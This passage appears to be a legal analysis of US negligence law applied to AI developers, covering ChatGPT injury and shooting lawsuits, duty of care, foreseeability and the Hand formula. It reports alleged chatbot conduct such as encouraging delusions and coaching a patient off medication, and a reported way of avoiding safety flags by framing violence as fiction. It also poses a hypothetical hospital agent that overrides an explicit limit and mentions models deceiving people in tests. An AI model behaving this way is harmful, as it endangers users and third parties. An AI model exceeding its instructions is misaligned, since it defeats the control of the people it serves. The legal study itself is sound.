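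Seven other suits followed in November 2025, four from the families of users who had died and three from users who said ChatGPT had harmed them. Their lawyers asked for a single judge to handle these cases together with the Raines', under a California procedure for suits in different counties that raise common questions. Each claimant keeps a separate case, but one judge supervises the exchange of evidence and rules on shared legal issues. According to the petition behind San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), all eight claimants blame design features that include a memory that stores intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, a habit of agreeing with the user and constant encouragement to keep talking. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI did not test the system reasonably or warn people about the danger.

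OpenAI supported the request. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did the bank that represents the estate of a woman killed by a ChatGPT user. Judge Stephen Murphy granted it on 3 February 2026. The proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number 5431, covered 12 cases after later additions. Until a coordination judge took over, Murphy stayed all the cases, including the Raines', which had been filed first, and barred further challenges to the claimants' pleadings.

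In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the claimants' lawyers, made up of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) describes the litigation as directed at Microsoft as well as OpenAI. Neither judge decided in these orders whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty, whether ChatGPT is a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output. As of December 2026, the court does not appear to have set a trial date.

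In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg also let a related suit proceed alongside the state cases. It was brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user who killed his mother and himself. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), Seeborg thought the state cases would not resolve every claim. He was deciding which court should hear the dispute, so the ruling doesn't show whether OpenAI was at fault.

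On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that represents several of the families, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued in the same month. They allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day schedule for stopping her seizure medication and told her not to mention it to her doctor. She died in February 2026.

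To argue that OpenAI was at fault, the Wans cite its published rules for its models. As IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains, those rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user asks, but give less force to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The parents say this shows that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and said it has since discontinued the model she used, though that would not excuse any carelessness while the model was in service.

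### Waiting for a jury or an appeal court

FIRE cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States, yet no jury appears to have returned a verdict in a chatbot injury case. The closest verdicts are against social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that in March 2026 courts in New Mexico and California delivered verdicts holding prominent social media companies liable for harm to young users. Those verdicts make it harder to claim that such cases can never succeed, but they don't settle whether chatbot developers are liable. Social media companies have a better Section 230 defence than OpenAI because they mostly carry what their users write. But a jury may find it easier to blame an endless feed than to decide what a chatbot should have said to one unhappy person.

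No appeal court appears to have decided whether a chatbot company owes its users a duty of care, whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. The product question may come up first in the Florida federal court where OpenAI has argued the point, in suits by victims of a 2025 university shooting. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company renewed its request for dismissal in late November, after the claimants had amended their complaints. Either side could eventually appeal a loss, but an appeal from a ruling for the claimants might have to wait until the case ends, as an appeal from Conway's ruling would have.

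State governments have meanwhile sued under consumer law, which lets them challenge the difference between what a company promised and what it sold without first establishing that the company owed a particular user a duty of care. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Arizona is one of the eight, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), so its attorney general can pursue OpenAI over ChatGPT's design even though a bereaved parent suing for negligence there might lose for lack of a duty of care.

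## Which kinds of harm does the duty cover?

The general duty of care fully covers bodily injury and property damage, which is one reason the families suing over chatbot suicides can rely on it. It covers emotional distress and financial loss only in narrow circumstances. This matters for AI because a model that talks, trades and fills in forms can do serious harm without physically injuring anyone or damaging property.

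Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. If a careless driver wrecks a florist's van, the florist can claim the profits she loses while it is off the road. If the crash only closes her street and keeps customers away, she usually cannot claim her lost profits.

### Why courts protect money and feelings less

In August 1917 a dry dock company carelessly damaged the propeller of the steamship *Bjornefjord*, putting the ship out of service for two weeks. The company settled with the ship's owners, but the charterers, who had hired the ship, sued for their own loss of its use. They won in two courts, but the US Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint*. Justice Holmes (1927) reasoned that damaging the propeller wronged only its owners, and that the charterers lost money only through their contract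 with the owners, which the dry dock had not known about.

New York's highest court took a similar approach to careless statements. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. certified that a rubber importer, Fred Stern & Co., had a net worth of more than $1 million. Stern was insolvent, and its employees had recorded about $700,000 of invented sales. The accountants knew Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and supplied 32 copies, but nobody told them which lenders. One lender, Ultramares, lost its money when Stern went bankrupt, and a jury awarded it $187,576.

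Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, agreed that a jury could find the audit careless but held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care, because such a duty could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for a single mistake. In *MacPherson*, he had extended a car maker's duty to people who had no contract with it, but he distinguished that case because a manufacturer sets a physical force in motion, whereas the accountants had only released words. That distinction is harder to apply to AI agents, since the text an agent produces may be a command that moves money or shuts down a server.

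Courts make an exception where the parties have a special relationship. Cardozo had earlier held public weighers liable to a buyer who overpaid for beans because they certified the wrong weight. The weighers had given the buyer a copy of the certificate, whose whole purpose was to inform him. The accountants could also still be liable for fraud, and Cardozo ordered a new trial on that claim.

Modern courts still apply the rule, even when the harm is easy to foresee. Local businesses lost many of their customers because of a four-month gas leak in Los Angeles, but in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court held that they could not recover in negligence. Justice Cuéllar wrote for the court that such claims create "intractable line-drawing problems". According to the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2019), which had filed a brief in the case, the court admitted that its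 rule was the "least-worst" available.

The exceptions for emotional distress are also narrow. A pedestrian narrowly missed by a speeding car can often sue for the shock, because the driver's carelessness put her in the "zone of danger", where she was at risk of physical injury. In *Dillon v. Legg* (1968), California's supreme court also allowed some bystanders to claim after seeing a careless defendant kill a close relative, even if they were never in danger. Some special relationships also create a duty to avoid causing distress, such as that between an undertaker and the dead person's family, but selling someone a product rarely does. In 2011 a New Jersey appeal court held that a restaurant owed no duty to vegetarians who suffered distress after eating food that contained meat.

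### The remedial black hole

Ramakrishnan uses two examples to show how these limits affect AI. In the first, a careless developer releases a sales agent that malfunctions and defrauds a customer. She loses money but suffers no injury or property damage, and she has never dealt with the developer. She could compare herself to the buyer of beans, because the agent made its false statements directly to her. But the weighers knew who would rely on their certificate, whereas the developer built its agent for businesses to use with any customer. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the developer is in the same position as the accountants in *Ultramares* and owes her no duty of care.

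In the second example, a carelessly released chatbot interacts sexually with a minor and causes severe emotional distress. The minor did not watch a relative die and was never in physical danger. A company's relationship with its user is closer to a restaurant's with its diners than to an undertaker's with a bereaved family. Judge Conway's ruling in *Garcia* does not settle this example, because Garcia's son had died.

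Ramakrishnan uses the term "remedial black-hole problem" for cases where negligence law gives the victim no claim, even though the company was careless and almost anyone would think the victim deserved compensation. He compares an AI sales agent to a stock trader's parrot that escapes and chatters about share prices. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice cannot sue the trader, and the ordinary rules on duty treat an AI system that carries out a fraud the same way.

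The gap is narrower if the company knew what its model was doing. Fraud and the intentional infliction of emotional distress are separate torts, and a company that kept a model running after learning of its behaviour might be liable for them. A company that only failed to test its model properly would probably not be liable for either.

### A duty that borrows from other wrongs

Ramakrishnan thinks a general duty on AI companies to avoid causing emotional distress or financial loss would go much too far. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said they felt as though a friend had died, and a general duty to avoid causing distress might have made the company liable for retiring its own product. Even a general duty not to enable fraud would be too broad, because a programming teacher could be sued whenever a former pupil cheated someone online.

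He proposes instead that developers should have to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person did them. An intentional tort is a civil wrong committed on purpose, such as deceit. The customer would have to show that the agent's conduct amounted to deceit by human standards and that the developer had been careless in building, testing or releasing it. The minor would have to show the same things, with intentional infliction of emotional distress in place of deceit. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not be liable.

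Ramakrishnan's best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let a foundation sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded the foundation, even though the loss was purely financial. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud. AI companies may have similar warnings, because researchers have seen models deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer is more closely connected to the fraud than an employer would be, because it made the agent rather than hiring it.

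He also argues that developers should not be able to deny the duty after promising governments that they would guard against such behaviour. This argument is weaker, as he partly concedes, because victims will struggle to show that they relied on those promises. Holding companies to their promises could also discourage them from making any.

### Treating the model as an employee or a product

Under vicarious liability, an employer must generally pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. In *Ultramares*, Cardozo held that the accounting firm would be liable for any fraud by its staff. Some scholars would make AI companies liable for their models in the same way, which would fill much of the gap. Ramakrishnan sees little difficulty in saying that a model has committed something like an intentional tort, because an agent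 that pursues ends can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

He objects that the employment analogy fails in many cases. An agent sent to buy party supplies might, for an unrelated reason, defraud someone it meets online, and that fraud would fall outside its "employment". A model that a stranger has downloaded no longer works for its developer.

The analogy can also direct attention to the wrong conduct. Suppose a user pretends to work on chemical weapons defence and persuades a model to explain how to make such a weapon. The model may have acted as sensibly as a person could have, while the company failed to monitor for suspicious requests. It is also difficult to decide whether a model was careless. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of competent doctors, but it would learn nothing from the comparison if most of those doctors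 used the same model.

These are strong objections to vicarious liability for a model's carelessness, but they matter less for deliberate wrongs. A sales agent that cheats a customer during a sale is doing its job dishonestly, much as a human salesperson might, so vicarious liability could cover Ramakrishnan's first example. The court would still have to decide whether the agent was working for the developer or for the business that used it. Vicarious liability also would not reach other firms whose carelessness contributed to the harm, such as an outside company that tested the agent badly, but a negligence rule could.

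Others prefer product liability. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, thinks it holds great promise and draws on how American law combines regulation of medical products with liability for the harm they cause. Under one common test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers expect. A chatbot that makes sexual advances to a child would fail that test, because parents do not expect this.

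Ramakrishnan considers this more promising than vicarious liability, but the test focuses on the buyer's expectations. In a 1998 case about fertiliser turned into a weapon, a federal appeals court rejected an injured person's claim partly because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Courts have also rarely allowed product liability claims for emotional harm, so classing the chatbot as a defective product might not help the minor. Ramakrishnan suggests using safety expectations within negligence law instead. A developer would have to take care not to cause financial or emotional harm by releasing a model that violates clear expectations, including those of people who never used it.

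### Would the wider duty have limits?

Cardozo worried that liability for careless words would cover almost the same ground as fraud, making it pointless to require proof of dishonesty. Ramakrishnan's proposal partly avoids this problem because, although the developer need only have been careless, the model must have behaved like a fraudster. He would begin with victims who reasonably believed the model, and he leaves open whether those who believed it unreasonably should recover. If a victim could not pay her landlord or suppliers, they would have no claim, because *Robins* would still apply.

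The definition of fraud could nevertheless make the duty very wide. Cardozo counted the "pretense of knowledge when knowledge there is none" as fraud, and chatbots sometimes state invented facts confidently. If a court applied his definition to a model, any such error that cost a user money might count as deceit, and the duty would come close to the general one that Ramakrishnan rejects. A court could avoid this by requiring evidence that the model used the falsehood to achieve something, as the sales agent did. That would be hard to prove, and some scholars doubt that AI systems have intentions at all.

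Someone must also decide what counts as wrongdoing by a model. For crimes, legislatures have already decided much of this. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both require large developers to plan for certain severe harms, including some that would be crimes if a human had caused them. Neither law was written to compensate the customer or the minor, but both show that legislators find it workable to compare a model's conduct to a human's crime.

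Judges would still choose which wrongs to borrow, and Ramakrishnan's harder examples show how far the list could grow. He would cover a model that publishes private information, although the existing privacy tort requires recklessness. He also considers an agent that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, leaving the owner to pay for an investigation. Ordinary tort law offers no remedy there, so a court would have to borrow from a federal computer crime statute. A claim over the Hugging Face break-in could raise the same problem. His furthest extension would cover a customer-service agent that makes an offer the business never authorised.

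AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while social norms about AI are still forming. Cardozo thought a change as large as the one the plaintiff sought in *Ultramares* should come from the legislature. Ramakrishnan considers his own proposals modest enough for judges to adopt. His view is most convincing for fraud, which is already unlawful everywhere in the United States, and least convincing for mistaken offers, which are not wrongs when people make them.

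### Harm to the public at large

Some harms fall on so many people that no individual claim fits them well. Suppose an AI agent disables a regional payment network for a day. The network's owner might have a claim for damage to its systems, but shops that lost a day's sales would be in the same position as the businesses near the gas leak. In 2001, New York's highest court refused to let retailers recover in negligence after part of an office building's wall collapsed and closed their street. A later ruling applied the same rule to a theatre near a construction accident and also rejected the theatre's nuisance claims.

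Public nuisance would help more if the government sued. New York courts apply it to conduct that endangers or injures people's property, health, safety or comfort. In *Davies v S.A. Dunn & Co., LLC*, a landfill case, a New York court described it as an offence against the state that a government agency would normally act to stop. Private claimants must show a special injury, different in kind from what the rest of the community suffered. The shops would find that difficult if every business in the region had lost sales. The state could still sue, as California has sued OpenAI, but an order to make agents safer would not compensate the shops for their lost sales.

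Loss of trust is even harder to fit into either tort. If convincing fake videos make people doubt genuine news, everyone is slightly worse off, but it is hard to say whose property, health, safety or comfort has suffered. Kolt (2024) argues that companies building AI systems have little incentive to prevent such diffuse harms because the harms fall on others, and that regulation is therefore needed.

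## Does the duty hold when a user or the AI agent itself does the harm?

The duty can hold in both cases, but the company has defences that it would lack if its own employees had injured the victim. If a user commits a crime with a model's help, the company can blame the user. If an agent does something its makers never imagined, the company can argue that nobody could have guarded against it. American negligence law does not automatically accept either defence.

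### Making someone else's crime more likely

Suppose a contractor leaves explosives in an unlocked shed beside a school, and a boy takes some and injures a classmate. The boy chose to light the fuse, but that does not excuse the contractor, because the main reason to lock the shed is to keep children away from the explosives. Under Section 19 of the Restatement (Third), conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's improper conduct.

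Under section 34, the usual limit on causation still applies when another person's independent act helped cause the harm. A contractor who left explosives unlocked would not be liable if a boy dropped a heavy crate of them on his classmate's foot, because the purpose of locking up explosives is to prevent explosions.

Either section matters only if the defendant owed a duty. Under section 37, someone whose conduct created no risk generally owes none, so an AI company will argue that the danger came entirely from the user. Claimants in California can reply with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's supreme court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts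 had created the risk. It also rejected a First Amendment defence, even though the station's conduct consisted only of speech.

The radio station in *Weirum* urged its listeners to hurry, whereas a chatbot usually answers what someone asks. How much *Weirum* helps a victim therefore depends on what the chatbot said, which is the main factual dispute over the shooting at Florida State University.

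Two people died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU). Police accuse Phoenix Ikner, then a student, of the attack, and he has pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. According to *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit* (Gold, 2026), her complaint alleges that Ikner sent ChatGPT thousands of messages, and that it told him how to operate weapons and when the campus would be busiest, and "inflamed and encouraged" his delusions. A survivor, Reese Gourley, also sued in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

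OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers available in public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. Field reports that in October the company told the court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. OpenAI has a fair point about causation, because a gunman who could have learned the same things from a campus timetable and a gun manual might have attacked anyway. But that point does not answer the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged him.

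Curley (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued in September that it had no way of knowing about the plan and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped the attack. Joshi's complaint, quoted in EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026), contends that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning imminent harm. It alleges that ChatGPT either failed to draw that conclusion or was never designed to recognise such a threat.

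Whether OpenAI could have known therefore depends on whether a company knows what its software has processed. The law usually attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, but no settled rule attributes to a company what its model has processed. A court could avoid the question, because negligence also covers what a defendant should have known. It would then ask whether a reasonable company would have had a system that flagged these conversations to a person.

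The broad Florida test for duty that Judge Conway applied in *Garcia* favours the claimants, but her ruling does not bind the court hearing the university cases. Joshi has also argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on OpenAI's renewed request for dismissal.

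The estate of Suzanne Adams has a more direct claim. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline reports that her estate alleges ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose". The separate federal suit for Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. If those allegations are true, ChatGPT supplied a motive as well as information, and OpenAI's position would be much closer to the radio station's.

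When Judge Seeborg let the federal suit go ahead, he observed that whether ChatGPT's design caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused her son's. He decided neither question. The Adams suit itself is part of the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

### When the company knows the user is dangerous

Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable to the pedestrian the friend hits. Lawyers call this negligent entrustment, which means supplying a thing to someone the supplier knows, or has reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), Florida's supreme court applied the idea to a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk customer, who then shot his former girlfriend and left her paralysed. The court held that she could sue the shop for negligence.

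The handgun makers in *Hamilton* owed no duty partly because they were remote from the shootings, whereas K-Mart's clerk dealt with the buyer in person. Knowing that a particular person is dangerous makes the harm easier to foresee. It also makes the precaution easy, because the shop only has to refuse one sale, a much lighter burden than refusing to sell rifles to anyone.

A chatbot company can be in the clerk's position if its monitoring singles out a user. A woman alleges this in *Doe v. OpenAI*, which she filed in San Francisco in 2026 over harassment by her former boyfriend. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* describes her complaint. She alleges that in August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated his account. The next day, she alleges, a safety team member reviewed conversations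 with titles such as "Violence list expansion", decided that the deactivation was a mistake and restored the account.

Doe says she wrote to OpenAI in November, named the man as her stalker and explained that he was using ChatGPT to write humiliating psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and then did nothing. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

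If Doe can prove this, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have known. A court may still hesitate to apply negligent entrustment to an online service, because the doctrine developed around physical things such as cars and guns. But the comparison with a car arguably favours her, since OpenAI could have closed the account at any moment, while an owner who learns that a borrower is drunk may have no way to get the car back.

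Her injuries could cause more difficulty. She alleges panic attacks, lasting fear and damage to her reputation, and courts protect people less fully against those harms than against physical injury. She would also have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, because a determined stalker can write letters without it. She argues that it let him produce long, authoritative-looking documents in greater volume and faster than he could have alone.

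Tying liability to knowledge could discourage companies from reviewing flagged accounts, much as Ramakrishnan fears that liability will discourage them from investigating risks. If courts considered only what a company actually knew, companies would be legally safest if they didn't review the accounts. The "reason to know" part of the rule reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because proving what a review would have revealed is much harder than proving what the company knew.

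### Warning the victim or the police

A duty to stop serving a dangerous user differs from a duty to tell other people about him. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient at a university hospital told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman whom the psychologist could easily have identified. Campus police detained the man briefly and let him go. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her parents, and he killed her. California's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

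The psychologist had not created the danger, so under the ordinary rule he would have owed Tarasoff no duty. His duty came from his special relationship with the patient. Section 41 of the Restatement lists other such relationships, including those between parents and young children, employers and employees, and jailers and prisoners. The list does not include chatbot companies and their users, but it is not exhaustive.

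California has also kept the therapist's duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable person. A later statute limits a therapist's liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

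These limits bear directly on the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in April, and dozens of suits have followed. According to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), the families allege that OpenAI's system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 for planning gun violence, and that the safety team recommended telling the authorities. Management allegedly chose only to close the account, and she opened another.

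In its own suit, filed in September, British Columbia makes the same allegation about the rejected recommendation (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). The province also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school (Engadget, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has acknowledged closing the first account and failing to prevent the second. It maintains that the conversations did not meet its threshold for telling the police, an "imminent and credible" risk (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities.

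An apology does not establish a legal duty. To win on the failure to call the police, the claimants would probably need a court to treat OpenAI somewhat like a therapist. They can point out that OpenAI reads flagged conversations, employs people to judge how dangerous a user is and already had a policy of referring some users to the police. OpenAI can answer that therapists know their patients and have professional training in assessing them, while its reviewers see excerpts from strangers. A broad duty could also lead to many police reports about harmless users, such as novelists, angry teenagers and people describing bad dreams, and it would make people in distress more hesitant to confide in a chatbot. *Thompson* is a further obstacle for the claimants, because no account of the June 2025 conversations suggests that she named the school or the people she later killed.

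The better claim is that ChatGPT added to the danger. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that Van Rootselaar's second account received advice on how to "never get flagged again" by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If the logs confirm this, the claimants could rely on *Weirum* and would not need a duty to warn. They could also argue that a company that has banned someone for violent content should take reasonable steps to stop that person from signing up again. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

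No court has decided whether OpenAI owed the Tumbler Ridge victims a duty. In September the company filed dozens of motions to dismiss, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, schools, mental-health services and gun laws. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that the company also pointed to the witnesses and records there. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat logs secret. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a central issue" is how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. She was ruling only on public access, but the issue she described is more about what ChatGPT did than about whom OpenAI failed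 to call.

### When nobody predicted what the agent did

An agent can also injure someone even when no user intends harm. The company then cannot blame a criminal, and its natural defence is that the agent's behaviour was unforeseeable.

American courts have argued about foreseeability since *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard knocked a parcel from a passenger's arms, and fireworks inside it exploded, injuring Helen Palsgraf some distance away on the platform. Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her from the guard's act. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes care to the public at large and that a jury should decide whether an injury is too remote. Most state courts still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, according to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu 2026), an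 article on injuries caused by AI agents that work with little or no human oversight.

Abungu imagines a hospital that relies on an agent to schedule treatment and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose the hospital had also told the agent never to change a surgeon's urgency rating, and the agent changed one to fill an empty room.

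The developer will describe the risk narrowly, saying that this agent, working with this hospital's data, combined its planning steps in a way no test had shown, and that no reasonable company could have predicted it would downgrade this patient. The family will say that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and that a hospital scheduler that does so can kill someone. Both descriptions are accurate, but the death looks foreseeable only under the family's.

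The effect of choosing between them varies by state. In Iowa, which follows section 7 of the Restatement, the court would presume a duty and the developer would need a policy reason to escape it. In New York, Abungu says, courts examine the particular facts at the duty stage, so a judge who accepted the narrow description could end the case before a jury heard it. He proposes that those courts instead recognise a general category, in which any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) of an agent counts as foreseeable for the purpose of duty. The family would still have to persuade a jury that the developer was careless and that the death was not too remote a consequence. The change would not help a family in Arizona, where a duty depends on a relationship or a public policy.

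Abungu favours claimants mainly because developers choose to build systems they cannot predict. They adopt large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models that people can inspect, and they give agents freedom to act because it is useful. He thinks it would be unfair to let developers rely on the resulting unpredictability. Even if unpredictability is inherent in the technology, he argues, ignoring a known risk is still a choice. Companies point to their spending on research into how models work, but he replies that they treat it as secondary to performance. Courts have often held that a practice can be careless even when it is common, so developers are not excused because the whole industry builds agents in the same way.

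His argument goes too far in suggesting that developers could use decision trees or other transparent models. No decision tree can do what a modern agent does, so the alternative is often a less capable agent, a more closely supervised one, or none. But the case for a duty doesn't depend on whether transparent models could replace agents. A developer that knows it cannot predict an agent's individual actions also knows that some of them may be harmful, and that is enough to require some care.

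Abungu considers an objection from the scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who argue that duties to prevent unforeseeable injuries are unfair and pointless, since nobody can take precautions against what nobody can foresee. The objection would be strong if preventing a mistake required predicting it exactly. But in the hospital case, the developer could have made the agent ask a nurse before changing any urgency rating, which would have prevented this death and many others the developer had never imagined. How broadly to describe the risk should therefore depend on the precaution the claimant says was missing. Section 34 supports this approach because its test is whether the harm resulted from the risks that made the conduct careless.

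Juries already reason this way when they decide whether someone breached a duty. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two people drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they created the same range of dangers.

Abungu would leave the jury's part of the test unchanged, so developers would still have a real chance of winning. In many states a claim can fail because the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, and an agent's behaviour may look like one. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would have courts apply the broad description at this stage too, so that a developer could be liable if it should have anticipated the general risk. Without such a rule, a family could win on duty before the judge and then lose the same argument before the jury.

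### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has removed one version of the defence. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. In the hospital case, neither the developer nor the hospital could defend itself by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

The statute does not make anyone liable, however, so the family must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The statute also expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault. The developer could therefore say that no reasonable company would have foreseen the agent's behaviour, or that the hospital had ignored its instructions to keep a nurse involved. The hospital could reply that the developer had sold it an agent that disregarded explicit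 limits.

If the jury blamed both the company and the user, California's rules on shared fault could require the company to pay all of the claimant's economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but only its own share of the damages for pain or grief. The jury would not assign any share of the fault to the agent itself.

A developer's lawyer could try to revive the banned argument by calling the agent's act "unforeseeable" instead of "autonomous", so judges will have to tell the two arguments apart. An expert could properly explain that careful testing would not have revealed the problem, because that evidence concerns what the company did. A bare statement that the agent made its own decision should fall within the ban, because it is not evidence of the company's care. The ban may also change less than it seems to, since an agent is not a legal person and courts might have refused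 anyway to treat its decision like a criminal's independent act.

The ban helps victims of human crimes much less. OpenAI can still point to Soelberg's choices in the Adams case, because the statute only stops a defendant from blaming the AI. A California statute would not ordinarily govern the Florida State University suits, and the Tumbler Ridge claimants may also lose its protection if Judge Corley sends their cases to British Columbia.

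## What does reasonable care require of a frontier AI company?

Reasonable care means the precautions that a reasonable company with the same knowledge would have taken at the time. No American court appears to have listed the precautions this standard requires of AI developers, so a claimant has to name a precaution the company should have taken and persuade a jury that it was worth taking. Jurors get little guidance. California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, tells them to decide how "a reasonably careful person would have acted" in the defendant's situation. Lawyers who want a more exact test often use a formula from a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

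### The Hand formula

In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines of some barges moored at a Manhattan pier, and several barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had gone ashore the previous afternoon. If he had been aboard, he could have raised the alarm in time for nearby tugs to save it.

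In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner of a barge had been careless in leaving it unattended. He compared the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). On his test, omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. He concluded that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have kept someone on board during daylight working hours.

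A precaution seldom removes a risk entirely, so the useful figure is how much it lowers P. Suppose a developer could delay a release for more testing, at a cost of $20 million, and the testing would cut the chance of a $50 billion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points lowers the expected harm by $50 million. Because the delay costs less than that, releasing the model without the tests would be careless.

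Ramakrishnan gives a more elaborate hypothetical example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, each more expensive than the last. The table shows what each step up adds.

| Safety regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm this step averts | Expected saving to the developer |
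|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $20 million |

Every step passes the test, because each prevents far more harm than it costs. But a developer can't lose more than it owns, so one that considered only its own money would stop at the basic regime, even if it expected to pay whenever the harm occurred. In the Hand formula, L is the whole loss, including any part the company couldn't pay, so the prospect of bankruptcy doesn't justify taking less care.

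### Missing numbers and benefits to others

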